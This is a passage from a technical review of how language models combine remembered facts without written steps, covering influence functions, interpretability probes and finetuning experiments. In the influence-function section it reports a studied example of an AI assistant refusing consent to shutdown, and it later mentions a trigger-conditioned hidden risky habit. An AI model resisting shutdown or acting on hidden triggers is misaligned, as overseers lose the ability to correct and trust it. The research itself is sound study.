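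They then calculated the share of the remaining questions that a model answered correctly when it knew both facts. They call this share latent composability, the reverse of the compositionality gap. In the example with 100 questions, suppose the model had guessed 8 of its 48 correct answers. Excluding those 8 questions lowers the share from 48 out of 80 (60%) to 40 out of 72 (56%).

In practice, the precautions made a much bigger difference. Without them, models scored about three times as high on a similar mix of questions. The researchers also searched one of the public collections for the celebrities and answers in a set of questions by Press and colleagues. For 85% of the questions, at least one document contained both the celebrity and the answer. Success on those questions is therefore weak evidence of reasoning, although models didn't necessarily use a shortcut on all of them, since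 two names can appear in the same document without any connection.

Searching for names can't catch every shortcut. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes models that did arithmetic without written steps and ignored the order of the operations. They did well when the questions followed a fixed template but failed when the premises came in random order.

### Countries and years

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models. GPT-4o answered 92.8% of the questions correctly when it could write out its reasoning, but 7.6% when it had to answer immediately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scored 8.4% without writing out its reasoning, and did no better when the researchers told it to think step by step internally.

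These averages combine very different results for questions that pass through a country and questions that pass through a year:

| Bridge entity | Example | Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | The national anthem of the country where a university is | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | The Nobel laureate in literature in the year a person was born | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |

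Year questions make up 96% of the set, so they almost entirely determine the overall score. If both types had counted equally, GPT-4o would have scored about 45%. The imbalance comes from the filtering, because documents that mention a person or university also tend to mention facts about their country, but are less likely to mention who won a prize in the year the person was born. A single score for silent two-hop reasoning is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what kinds of question it covers.

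The question about Taylor Swift and the Nobel Prize belongs to the harder type. Qwen 2 72B, an open model from Alibaba, failed a similar one. It could state that Nyenrode Business University was founded in 1946 and that Hermann Hesse won that year's Nobel Prize in Literature. But when asked who won the prize in the year the university was founded, it named Albert Camus.

Leftover shortcuts probably don't explain the high scores on country questions. Yang and colleagues also searched Google for pages that mention both the subject and the answer, and removed any question for which they found one. For the five models with enough questions left, the score fell by only 3% of its previous value on average. Models are also unlikely to have guessed the country from the name, since the researchers had removed every question that GPT-3.5 or Claude 3 Haiku could answer that way.

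The researchers suggest that models more often learn facts about countries together during pretraining, but they stress that nobody has tested this. Their explanation would fit the results of Karmim and colleagues, whose small models answered two-hop questions only about people who had appeared in combined sentences. Writers often refer to a country indirectly and then mention its capital or anthem, but they presumably have less reason to refer to a year as someone's year of birth and then mention that year's Nobel laureates.

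However, the two types of question also differ in what they ask for. The country questions ask for anthems, country codes and founding dates, while the year questions mostly ask for prizewinners and host cities. The year questions may therefore be hard because of the second fact, not the bridge entity. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask for the same kind of answer through different bridge entities.

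### Results for newer models

Results of this kind that rule out shortcuts seem to be missing for the leading models of 2026. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested several large open models on other questions that combine remembered facts, without letting them write out any steps.

One task asked for the last letter of a name that the model had to work out. For the capital of the Indian state of Haryana, for example, the model had to recall Chandigarh and then answer "h". DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly 61% of the time and Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, 69%. The second step is spelling, which may be easier than recalling another fact.

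Another task was to add two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Neither fact depends on the other, so the model can look up both at the same time, but it still has to add them. DeepSeek-V3 got 21% of these right and Kimi K2 got 27%. Kimi K2.5, a 2026 model that normally reasons in writing, got 39% when the researchers suppressed that reasoning.

These scores don't measure the compositionality gap, because some errors may come from facts the model didn't know. They also don't establish whether newer models have overcome the difficulty with years. Greenblatt's questions about Nobel laureates do require a year as an intermediate step, and his informal tests suggest that leading models have improved a lot since GPT-4.

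*Think Fast* (June 2026) tests more recent models more broadly, using 43 benchmarks that they had to answer without a chain of thought. It reports the results as a time horizon, the length of task a model can handle, measured by how long the task takes a person. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, had a time horizon of about three minutes. The paper estimates that time horizons double about once a year, with a wide margin of uncertainty.

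The time horizon measures unwritten computation in general, not specifically the combining of remembered facts, so a model could improve its time horizon just by getting better at mental arithmetic. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), for example, GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of four-digit multiplications right without writing any steps.

### How influence functions work

None of these scores shows which training documents an answer came from. The direct way to find out would be to remove a document, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. Doing this for every document would take far too much computation, so researchers use influence functions to estimate the result without retraining.

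Let *θ* stand for the model's weights and L(z, θ) for its error on document *z*. In the ideal case, training finds the weights θ\* that minimise the average error over all *N* documents. Now give one document, *z*ₘ, a small extra weight *ε*. The best weights become

θ\*(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(zₘ, θ).

Let *f* be the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of the model's answer. The influence of the document is the rate at which *f* changes as *ε* increases from zero:

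influence = −∇f(θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zₘ, θ\*).

Here ∇L is the gradient of the error on the document, and ∇f is the gradient of *f*. Without the middle term, the formula would be the product of two gradients that Krasheninnikov and colleagues used to explain the effect of their reliable tag.

The Hessian, *H*, describes how sharply the average error over all the training data curves as the weights change. If the error curves sharply for some weight, even a small change to that weight would make the model worse on many other documents, so one extra document can't move it far. Multiplying by *H*⁻¹ accounts for this.

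Suppose a network has two weights, and learning the document would push both up equally, so ∇L = (−1, −1). The curvature is 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second, so H⁻¹∇L = (−0.1, −1). The document's influence is 0.1 on an answer that depends only on the first weight (∇f = (1, 0)) and 1 on an answer that depends only on the second (∇f = (0, 1)). Using the gradients alone, without the curvature, would give 1 for both answers.

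For a model with billions of weights, *H* would have billions of rows and columns. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) introduced an approximation that made the method practical for models with up to 52 billion weights. The approximation treats the layers as independent and ignores the weights that control attention.

In their results, an influence of 1 means that adding one copy of a document would raise the log-probability of the whole answer by 1, making it about 2.7 times as likely. Influences above 0.1 were rare.

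### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues compared four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. For most experiments, they searched at least 10 million passages from the pretraining data. In one example, an AI assistant says that it doesn't consent to being shut down because it enjoys living and learning. The researchers looked for the passages that made this reply more likely.

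For the smallest model, the most influential passages had only words in common with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". One was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies. For the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal is sorry that the human crew can't stay. Another influential passage described a man struggling to survive in a desert. The largest model seems to have drawn on the theme of survival, even in a text about a human.

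Influence was spread over many passages, and no single one dominated. This suggests that the model wasn't copying its reply from a particular document. To check that the method could detect copying, the researchers also used famous quotations, such as the opening of *Anna Karenina*. The most influential passages for these contained the quotation.

They also found a sign of the reversal curse without training a model on the facts. They wrote passages about an invented country and estimated how much each would help the model complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with "Zorald Pfaff". Passages had a strong influence when they mentioned the office before the name, but a much weaker one when the name came first. Deleting the office from a name-first passage did not change its influence, so that influence came from the name alone, not from the fact that Pfaff was president.

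### Learning a procedure instead of an answer

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to compare how language models recall facts with how they solve simple mathematical problems. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on its responses to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical problems, such as calculating the slope of a line between two points.

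The table shows how often the researchers found the answer in the 500 most influential documents. Finding it there would suggest that the model had memorised it.

| Questions | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical | 7.4% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found results of individual steps, such as 7 − 4 = 3, in documents outside the top 500. The sample therefore contained these results, but the model didn't seem to rely on the documents they appeared in.

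The influential documents often showed how to solve the problem. For each of the 20 slope questions, the 100 most influential documents for the 35B model included some that gave the method, for example as computer code or as the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers. Memorising each answer separately would not easily explain this pattern.

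This is good evidence that models can learn a general procedure from documents and apply it to new numbers. It is less direct evidence of out-of-context reasoning, because the prompt contained the numbers, the models wrote out their steps, and none of the questions required combining two remembered facts. Ruis and colleagues can't rule out that the models relied on rare documents outside the sample they studied, though they consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

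### How far to trust the estimates

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most tests. They blame errors in approximating H⁻¹ and finetuning that may stop before the weights converge. Their most fundamental objection is that a change in the weights doesn't necessarily lead to a corresponding change in behaviour.

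Ruis and colleagues had a more encouraging result when they removed influential documents from a 7B model's finetuning data and trained it again. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents chosen at random or by comparing gradients alone. Influence scores therefore contain some information, at least about groups of finetuning documents. The test doesn't show that the ranking of individual pretraining documents is accurate.

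Redundancy is also a problem because influence functions estimate the effect of each document separately. If thousands of pages state that Taylor Swift was born in 1989, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each may get a low score even though the model can't answer without the fact.

The method may also miss the kind of learning that matters most here. It estimates what happens when the trained weights change slightly, and Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss larger reorganisations of a network during training. Wang and colleagues' small model learned to combine facts through such a reorganisation, long after it had memorised the training data.

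Outside researchers can't use influence functions on most leading models because they have neither the weights nor the training documents. They have to rely on indirect checks. Yang and colleagues, for example, searched public documents in place of the real training data. Such a search can't rule out that a developer trained its model on text generated from a database of facts, which might state the two-hop answers directly. Yang and colleagues considered this very unlikely for the models they tested, partly because those models did so badly without written steps. That reason would not apply to a newer model that did well without them.

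Yang and colleagues could avoid this uncertainty with OLMo 7B, whose developers published its training data and 557 checkpoints. They found 110 questions for which the model could recall both facts at some point in training and didn't seem to be guessing, and for which no training passage contained both the subject and the answer. The model answered 13 of these correctly at one or more checkpoints. In 12 of the 13 cases, it began answering correctly only after it had learned both facts.

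We would expect this order if the model was combining the facts. However, counting a success at any checkpoint gives the model many chances to be right by luck. The researchers tried to exclude questions it could guess, but 13 successes are too few to show how reliable the ability is or which kinds of fact it covers.

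## Where in the network the unstated steps are computed

If a model combines two facts without writing anything down, the bridge entity that links them should be represented somewhere inside the network before the model answers. Researchers with access to the model's weights can look for it.

### Hidden states and three tools

As a model processes a prompt, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, known as the token's hidden state. In Llama 3 8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. It starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds something to it:

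new state = old state + attention output + MLP output.

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP processes each token separately and seems to store much of the model's knowledge. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's state into probabilities for the next token.

The logit lens converts a hidden state from an earlier layer into word probabilities, using the step the model normally applies to its final layer. If "Lennon" gets a high probability, the state probably contains information about Lennon. A newer method, Patchscopes, inserts the state into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe what the state represents. The prompt contains descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by "x". Researchers replace the state of "x" with the one they are examining, and the model may continue with a description of John Lennon. This often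 works in early layers, where the logit lens produces nothing recognisable.

A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict some property, such as the reliability tags that Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for. It can find information in forms that the other methods miss.

The third tool, activation patching, replaces a hidden state with one from another prompt, as in the experiments on grokking. If inserting a state from the question about "Imagine" changes the answer about another song to "Yoko Ono", that state influenced the answer.

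Of the three tools, only replacement shows that a state affects the answer, while the other two show only a correlation. Patchscopes also replaces a state, but in an unrelated prompt, so it too shows only what the state contains. Even replacement doesn't prove that the bridge entity changed the answer, because a state carries other information that could have done so.

### One question followed through the layers

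In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced how language models process prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The two most important positions are "Imagine", where the model has already processed "the performer of" and so has enough information to identify Lennon, and "is", where it has to produce the answer.

In their account, the early layers identify Lennon at the word "Imagine". Attention in the middle layers then carries this information to the word "is", where the upper layers retrieve Yoko Ono.

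They tested this on six models with questions built from Wikidata. They excluded questions that a model could answer with part of the prompt missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the first position in 46% of cases, starting at layer 8.9 of 32 on average. It found the answer at the last position in 74% of cases, starting at layer 13.5 on average.

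So for more than half of the correct answers, Patchscopes didn't find the bridge entity where the account predicts. The method may have missed the entity, or the model may have reached the answer another way.

To test the middle stage, the researchers stopped the last token from attending to "Imagine" in seven neighbouring layers and checked whether the answer changed. They also used two methods of reading the model's internal states. Depending on the model, 78% to 97% of correct answers showed signs of a transfer on at least one of the three methods, so only part of this evidence is causal.

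### Measuring each hop separately

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues measured the two hops separately in Llama 2 in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024). They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity linking the two hops is Stevie Wonder.

For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and calculated

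recall = log P(first token of "Stevie Wonder" | hidden state).

A second prompt replaced "Superstition" with "Thriller", which Stevie Wonder didn't sing. If the model identifies the singer, recall of Stevie Wonder should be higher with "Superstition" than with "Thriller". By chance, this would happen half the time.

For the second hop, they shifted the hidden state *x* slightly in the direction that raises recall fastest:

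x + α ∇recall(x).

If the model uses the bridge entity, its predictions should then become more like those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". By chance, this would again happen half the time. The table shows how often each test succeeded at the best layer.

| | Chance | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop | 50% | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| Second hop | 50% | 64% | 65% | 61% |

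Larger models were better at the first hop but not at the second. This could help explain why the compositionality gap shrank so little as early models got larger. Both tests succeeded on the same prompt at most 46% of the time in the 7B model, compared with 25% by chance.

The results behind these averages vary widely by type of question. The 70B model showed both hops in more than 64% of prompts for 12 of the 52 types. One of the most consistent types asked for the national anthem of the country led by a given president. In the later study of shortcuts, models also did best on questions whose intermediate answer is a country.

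The second test shows causation because it changes the state. But the change is tiny, so the test shows which way the predictions move but not how far. A model could pass both tests and still give the wrong answer.

### Bridge entities that appear too late

Balesni and colleagues pointed out that a model can't use a fact stored in a layer that the computation has already passed. Biran and colleagues looked for this problem in questions where the model had learned both facts but failed to combine them.

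In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 11.9 on average when the model failed, three layers later than when it succeeded. The timing alone is weak evidence, because four of the six models showed a delay but in the other two the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier when the model failed.

In their stronger test, back-patching, they ran a prompt, saved a hidden state from a later layer, then ran the same prompt again with that state inserted at the same position in an earlier layer. If the state at "Imagine" encodes Lennon by layer 15, inserting it at layer 5 gives the model more layers in which to use that information.

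Moving the state repaired between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and position. In Llama 3 8B, moving the state at "Imagine" repaired 39%, and moving the one at the last token repaired 47%. The researchers added no outside information, so the model must have had what it needed to answer.

However, Biran and colleagues counted a failure as repaired if any pair of layers gave the right answer. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs, so some repairs may be luck. They also note that back-patching isn't yet a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which pair will work. Looped transformers are designed to pass every state through the layers a second time, and this helped small models combine facts.

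### Answers that appear before the intermediate steps

If a model works through the facts in order, each bridge entity should appear in an earlier layer than the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that this order does not always hold in longer chains. The study applied Patchscopes to two-, three- and four-hop questions that the models answered correctly. The table shows the average layer at which each entity first became readable.

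| Model and number of hops | First bridge entity, at the subject of the question | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, two hops | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, three hops | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, four hops | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J 6B, two hops | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J 6B, three hops | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J 6B, four hops | 5.4 | 9.5 |

With two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable before the final answer, as expected. With four hops, Llama's final answer was readable before the first bridge entity, even after the researchers filtered out noisy readings. This reversal was much weaker in GPT-J, where on average the answer never came before the first bridge entity, though with three hops it came slightly before the second.

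Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many possibly relevant facts at once, including some from later in the chain, and that attention in deeper layers then selects the answer. On this account, the step-by-step sequence is only the most likely path in short questions. A model can fail because the early layers recall too little or the deeper layers don't select the right item.

An answer that is readable early in the network could also be a guess. A question that ends by asking for a capital or a continent may prompt common answers before the model has computed the right one. The researchers required the models to know every fact in the chain, but that doesn't rule out guessing.

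Liu and colleagues therefore tested whether the early signal affects the answer. They replaced single states with states from a run with noise added to the subject, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, replacing early states at the last few tokens had a larger effect than replacing those at the subject. In Llama, it had a much smaller effect. The early answer was therefore easier to read in Llama, even though Llama relied on it less. This is a good reason not to assume that a model uses an answer just because it can be read from the model's states. Liu and colleagues describe their interpretation of the early signal as a hypothesis, and they tested only these two fairly small models.

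### Answers without a detectable intermediate step

Khandelwal and Pavlick found that a model may process questions with the same logical structure in different ways. They mainly studied Llama 3 3B, with ten solved examples in each prompt. When the model had to translate a word's opposite into Spanish, the logit lens showed the English opposite in earlier layers and the Spanish word in later ones. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the logit lens did not show the director's name at any layer, even when the model gave the right year.

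Small changes to a task could matter too. Adding 10 and doubling showed a different pattern from adding 100 and doubling. In 82% of examples, the signal for the intermediate result was either very weak or strong.

To explain the difference, they tested how well adding the same shift to every example of a task could turn the input's embedding into the answer's. The better this worked, the less the model showed an intermediate step (r² = 0.65). Intermediate steps were much more weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22), so answering directly was not simply a sign of failure.

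Patchscopes and an intervention on the states gave results similar to those from the logit lens, so it is less likely that the logit lens missed a representation of the director that doesn't resemble a word. The model may have learned a direct association between a film and a year, which would be hard to call reasoning.

The three accounts explain different observations:

| Observation | Facts retrieved in order | Broad recall, then selection | Direct association |
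|---|---|---|---|
| In two-hop questions, the bridge entity appears before the answer | Expected | Possible, as the likeliest path | Unexplained |
| Moving a later state to an earlier layer repairs some failures | Expected, since the second lookup gets another chance | Possible, if it strengthens early recall | Unexplained |
| In longer chains, the answer can appear first | Contradicts a strict order | Expected | Possible |
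| Some correct answers show no bridge entity | Possible only if the tools missed it | Possible | Expected |

Retrieval in order has the strongest causal evidence on two-hop questions, but it can't be the only mechanism. Broad recall fits more of the observations, partly because its predictions are less precise.

### From a person's city to the language spoken there

In all these experiments, the network learned the facts during pretraining, so nobody knew when or where it had stored them. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) instead added facts by finetuning and compared the network before and after.

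Researchers finetuned OLMo 7B on sentences such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo", with 20 invented people randomly paired with 20 real cities. They then had the model complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak". The model ranked the correct language first among the 20 options every time. This is a version of the example of Ann from Lyon in which the first fact, where the person lives, is invented and the second, which language people speak there, is real.

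Feng and colleagues sort the parts of the network that make this possible into three groups. Each part is an MLP or an attention head at a particular layer and token position.

| Role | In the example | How the researchers identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Call up the fact (upstream) | Represent "John Doe" in a form the stored fact responds to | They matter more for the answer once later layers have their finetuned weights |
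| Store the fact (informative) | Link John Doe to Tokyo | Putting only their finetuned weights into the original network makes "Japanese" more likely |
| Draw the consequence (downstream) | Go from Tokyo to Japanese | With their original weights, they make "Japanese" more likely when they receive input from finetuned earlier layers |

If R is the log-probability of "Japanese" and C is one part of the network, its score for storing the fact is

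R(original network with C's finetuned weights) − R(original network).

The parts of the network that compute the consequence don't need to change, because they already link Tokyo to Japanese and only have to receive "Tokyo" from the new fact.

Testing every part separately would be slow, so Feng and colleagues estimated the scores from gradients. The fact about John Doe was stored mainly in the MLPs of the early and middle layers, at the tokens of his name. The late layers mapped Tokyo to Japanese at the last token.

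### Why it matters which layer stores the fact

Feng and colleagues also reversed the order of new and known facts. They finetuned the model on "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe", then asked it for the mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji Temple. The model first has to get from the temple to Tokyo using what it already knows, then use the new fact.

They repeated both experiments with some layers frozen, so finetuning could not change the weights in those layers. The table shows the average rank of the correct answer, where 0 means the model always ranked it first and random guessing would give 9.5.

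| Frozen layers | Language spoken in John Doe's city | Mayor of the temple's city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| All 32 (no finetuning) | 9.3 | 9.5 |

In the first three rows, the model recalled the new facts perfectly. But when it could store John Doe's city only in the last eight layers, it could hardly use that fact to infer his language, because too few layers remained for the second step. For the mayor question, the model identifies Tokyo first, so the new fact has to be in the later layers.

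These results support Balesni and colleagues' suggestion that models can fail because they store facts in the wrong order. With no layers frozen, OLMo did worse when it had to go from a real fact to an invented one, as the experiments on small models would suggest, and so did Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B.

*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2026) found two similar routes by inserting selected finetuned weights into the original model. The model could retrieve a new relation while processing the entity's name or at the final token. Either route was sometimes enough, but in other cases the model needed both.

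*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which support new inferences, from "inert" facts, which a model can recall but not build on in a given task. One test is whether a model that has learned to associate Paris with a crab gives the same answer for Munich. Facts supported more of these inferences if a simple linear method could read them from the network before finetuning, and this predicted generalisation better than whether the model could recall them.

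### How pretraining could teach a model to use new facts

OLMo had no training data about John Doe before finetuning, yet finetuning stored his city in a form that other parts of the network could use. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model learns to do this when it is trained on the consequences of facts it has already stored. If it has stored where someone lives and is then trained on a sentence about which language that person speaks, it can memorise the sentence or learn to derive the language from the city. Learning to derive it also helps the model predict which languages other people speak. If the sentence about language comes first, the model has no stored city to derive it from.

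To test this, they needed a kind of consequence that the model couldn't already know, so they invented the relations "dax" and "wug" and assigned each city a random animal. If Tokyo's animal is the tiger, "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained OLMo on both kinds of sentence for 80 people, then finetuned it on only the "dax" sentences for 20 new people and asked for the animals.

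The model was much better at making these inferences when it had learned the facts before their consequences, or both mixed together. It did significantly worse when it had learned all the consequences first, although it had learned the training sentences successfully in every order. It still made some correct inferences in that case, so there must be another way to learn to make them, which the researchers couldn't identify.

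They then tried to transfer the ability to another copy of the model. They took the change in weights from learning the consequences after the facts and added it to a copy that had learned different cities for the same people:

W(new) = W(other cities) + [W(facts, then consequences) − W(facts)].

The new model should give the original animals if this change contained only memorised sentences, and the animals of the new cities if it contained a way to get from a city to its animal.

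The average rank of the animals that followed from the new cities improved from 9.1 to 1.1. When the researchers instead added the change from learning the consequences alone, the average rank was 8.4. This difference is good evidence that the model had learned a procedure it could apply to other facts. It had also partly memorised the original sentences, since their animals moved up the ranking to 3.3.

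These experiments imitate pretraining by training a model further on a small artificial dataset, and the results depend heavily on the settings. At a higher learning rate, OLMo learned the facts equally well but was much worse at inferring their consequences. The effects were weaker in the other three models, and in some settings the order of the data made little difference.

### One constant vector for a hidden pattern

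Inferring a hidden city from thousands of distances may require a much simpler change to the model. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels, Clive-Griffin and colleagues studied what finetuning had added to Gemma 3 12B. They used the coded cities and unnamed functions from *Connecting the Dots*, as well as choices between risky and safe options.

The experiments used LoRA finetuning, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Training an addition to a single layer worked as well as training additions to all layers on the risk task, and better on the functions and cities tasks, probably because the model overfitted less.

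The researchers then compared what the added part contributed to hidden states for different texts, including a passage about Admiral Nelson's pursuit of an enemy fleet. The contributions almost always lay along the same line, whatever the text was about. Finetuning had therefore come close to adding one constant vector:

h → h + v,

where *h* is the hidden state and *v* is the steering vector.

This similarity alone doesn't show that the vector causes the inferences, so the researchers extracted the vector from the finetuned model and added it to the original one. For the function 3*x* + 2, this gave the original model some of the ability to describe the function, though less reliably than finetuning did.

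A stricter test kept the model's weights fixed and trained only a vector, initially random, to improve the model's predictions on the training examples. The vector was added only at the tokens of the code name for the cities and functions, and only at the last token before the answer for the risk task. On questions about the hidden city, function or habit, the model did at least as well as after finetuning.

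Wang and colleagues also favour the view that training activates a concept the model already has. Logit lens results partly support this for the safe-choice model, where the words closest to the vector included "cautious" and "lowering". For the Tokyo vector, the logit lens gave only unrelated word fragments.

The vector also doesn't simply replace the code name's representation with the city's usual one. The researchers calculated the average difference between the hidden states for a known concept and for its code name. Adding this difference worked in early layers, but the trained vectors pointed in quite different directions. Vectors from separate training runs also differed from each other, so the network can apparently reach the same concept in several ways.

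A constant vector can even produce behaviour that depends on the prompt. In another task, the model learned to choose risky options only when a trigger was present. The same vector worked with and without the trigger, possibly because it made the last token attend to the trigger when there was one. The model could not report this habit, but neither could a model finetuned in the ordinary way, so the task doesn't show whether self-reports need more than a vector.

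The trained vector supports Treutlein and colleagues' conclusion that the model infers the hidden value during training rather than when it answers. The vector has only a few thousand numbers, so it can't store thousands of separate distances for the model to compare when asked for the city's name. The model's weights never change, so everything else it says about Tokyo must come from knowledge it already had.

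John Doe's case is different because finetuning stores only his city, Tokyo, so the model still has to infer Japanese from it in the forward pass.

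## A mathematical account of true and false inferences

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that the same mechanism produces both sensible and unfounded inferences, and they analyse it mathematically in a very small network. For example, a model that learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo might sensibly infer that he speaks Japanese. But if the few other Tokyo residents in its finetuning data all happen to program in Java, the model might also infer that he programs in Java, although living in Tokyo is no reason to think so.

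### Sensible and arbitrary pairs

Huang and colleagues finetuned five language models on statements about 100 invented people, in five groups of 20. Everyone in a group shared a fact and a second statement paired with it, which the researchers call an implication. In one group, for example, everyone was born in Brazil and codes in Assembly, a programming language. The training data included the fact for all 20 people in each group but the implication for only four. The researchers then tested whether each model would supply the implication for the other 16.

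They did this with five kinds of pairs. One kind matched cities with the languages people speak there. The other four were arbitrary: cities with the wrong languages (such as Paris with Mandarin), countries with programming languages, professions with disliked colours, and sports with kinds of music.

The table shows the average rank of the expected answer among ten options, made up of the five facts and the five implications. A rank of 0 means that the model always gave the expected answer the highest probability. Random guessing would give 4.5. A model that always ranked the five programming languages above the other options, but in random order, would average 2.

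| Model | City, its language | City, wrong language | Country, programming language | Profession, disliked colour | Sport, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

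Because these are ranks, they don't show how often a model would have given the expected answer. But 17 of the 20 results for arbitrary pairs are below 2, which suggests the models usually learned at least part of the association. Qwen failed on two of the pairs. With the wrong languages, a rank near 1, like Llama's, could mean the model still put the real language first and the taught one second.

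The researchers tried six learning rates for each model and pair, and reported the best result on the test people. The table therefore shows how well finetuning can teach a false association under favourable settings, not how often it does so in an ordinary run.

They also ran a test with 500 names of real people from PopQA, a public question set. They randomly paired ten birthplaces with ten sports and included the sport for half of the people. The average rank of the expected sport ranged from 0.68 for Gemma to 3.30 for Qwen, compared with 4.5 expected by chance. Llama's result varied too much between runs to interpret.

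### Why success counts as hallucination

A high score on the arbitrary pairs is undesirable because it reflects unsupported inferences. The expected answer is Assembly only because the researchers assigned that language to people from Brazil. A model that has learned the pattern will state that a new person from Brazil codes in Assembly, although this appears in no document and being born in Brazil is no reason to believe it.

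The model's conclusion fits the evidence in its training data. All four people from Brazil whose programming language is given there use Assembly, and people from the other countries use something else. A statistician who knew nothing about countries or programming might draw the same conclusion. It is a mistake because a person's country of birth doesn't determine their programming language, which is general knowledge that the training examples don't contain. The same statistical pattern can therefore support a true inference or a false one, and it is impossible to tell which from the finetuning data alone.

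The sensible pair is also harder to compare with the others because the models may not have needed the four examples to infer it. Feng and colleagues had already found that OLMo could infer John Doe's language after learning only which city he lives in. Huang and colleagues suggest that the sensible pair was easier because it agreed with what the models had learned in pretraining. Their experiments therefore show that large models make both kinds of inference, but they don't show that both come from the same mechanism, a claim that rests more on the theory.

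### One network written in two ways

The theoretical network has a single attention layer. It reads a person and a relation, such as "Raul" and "speaks", and gives every possible answer a score. If it pays fixed and equal attention to both words, the score of answer *a* is

score(a) = W(a, person) + W(a, relation).

*W* is a table of weights with a row for each answer and a column for each word the network can read. The column for "speaks" has higher weights for languages than for cities, and the column for "Raul" must have a higher weight for the correct language than for the other languages.

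In a real transformer, this table is the product of two matrices. The value matrix, W_V, turns each word into a list of internal numbers, and the output matrix, W_O, turns those numbers into scores for the answers:

W = W_O W_Vᵀ.

Theorists often merge the two matrices into one to simplify their proofs. Huang and colleagues show that the merged and factorised networks learn different things, even though the factorised network can represent exactly the same tables as the merged one when it has enough internal numbers.

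The factorised and merged networks were both trained on data about 80 people and 20 pairs of fact and implication. Each pair applied to four people, but the data included the implication for only one of them. Both networks learned the training data perfectly, but only the factorised network also gave the right implications for the other three people in each group.

The merged network fails because each person has a separate column. Training on "Alice speaks French" changes the columns for "Alice" and "speaks", but not Raul's. Training on "Raul lives in Paris" changes Raul's column, but doesn't favor one language over another. Zhu and colleagues had used a similar argument to explain the reversal curse. Huang and colleagues prove that, from symmetric starting weights, the merged network can't do better than random guessing among the 20 implications, even if its attention weights are also trained.

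The factorised network uses the same output matrix for every person. Alice and Raul both live in Paris, so training tends to give them similar internal numbers. When the network then learns to turn Alice's numbers into "French", it also raises Raul's score for "French".

### Why training favours the inference

Many tables fit the training data, including some in which Raul speaks no particular language. Which one the network learns depends on gradient descent, the method that adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error.

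The margin is the difference between the right answer's score and a wrong answer's score. After a network answers every training question correctly, training can still reduce the loss by making the weights larger. Earlier mathematical work shows that, as the weights grow, their proportions approach those of the smallest weights that give every training question a margin of at least 1.

For the merged network, "smallest" refers to the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. For the factorised network, it refers to the combined size of the two matrices. The smallest possible combined size for a given table is

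min ½(‖W_O‖_F² + ‖W_V‖_F²) = ‖W‖\*,

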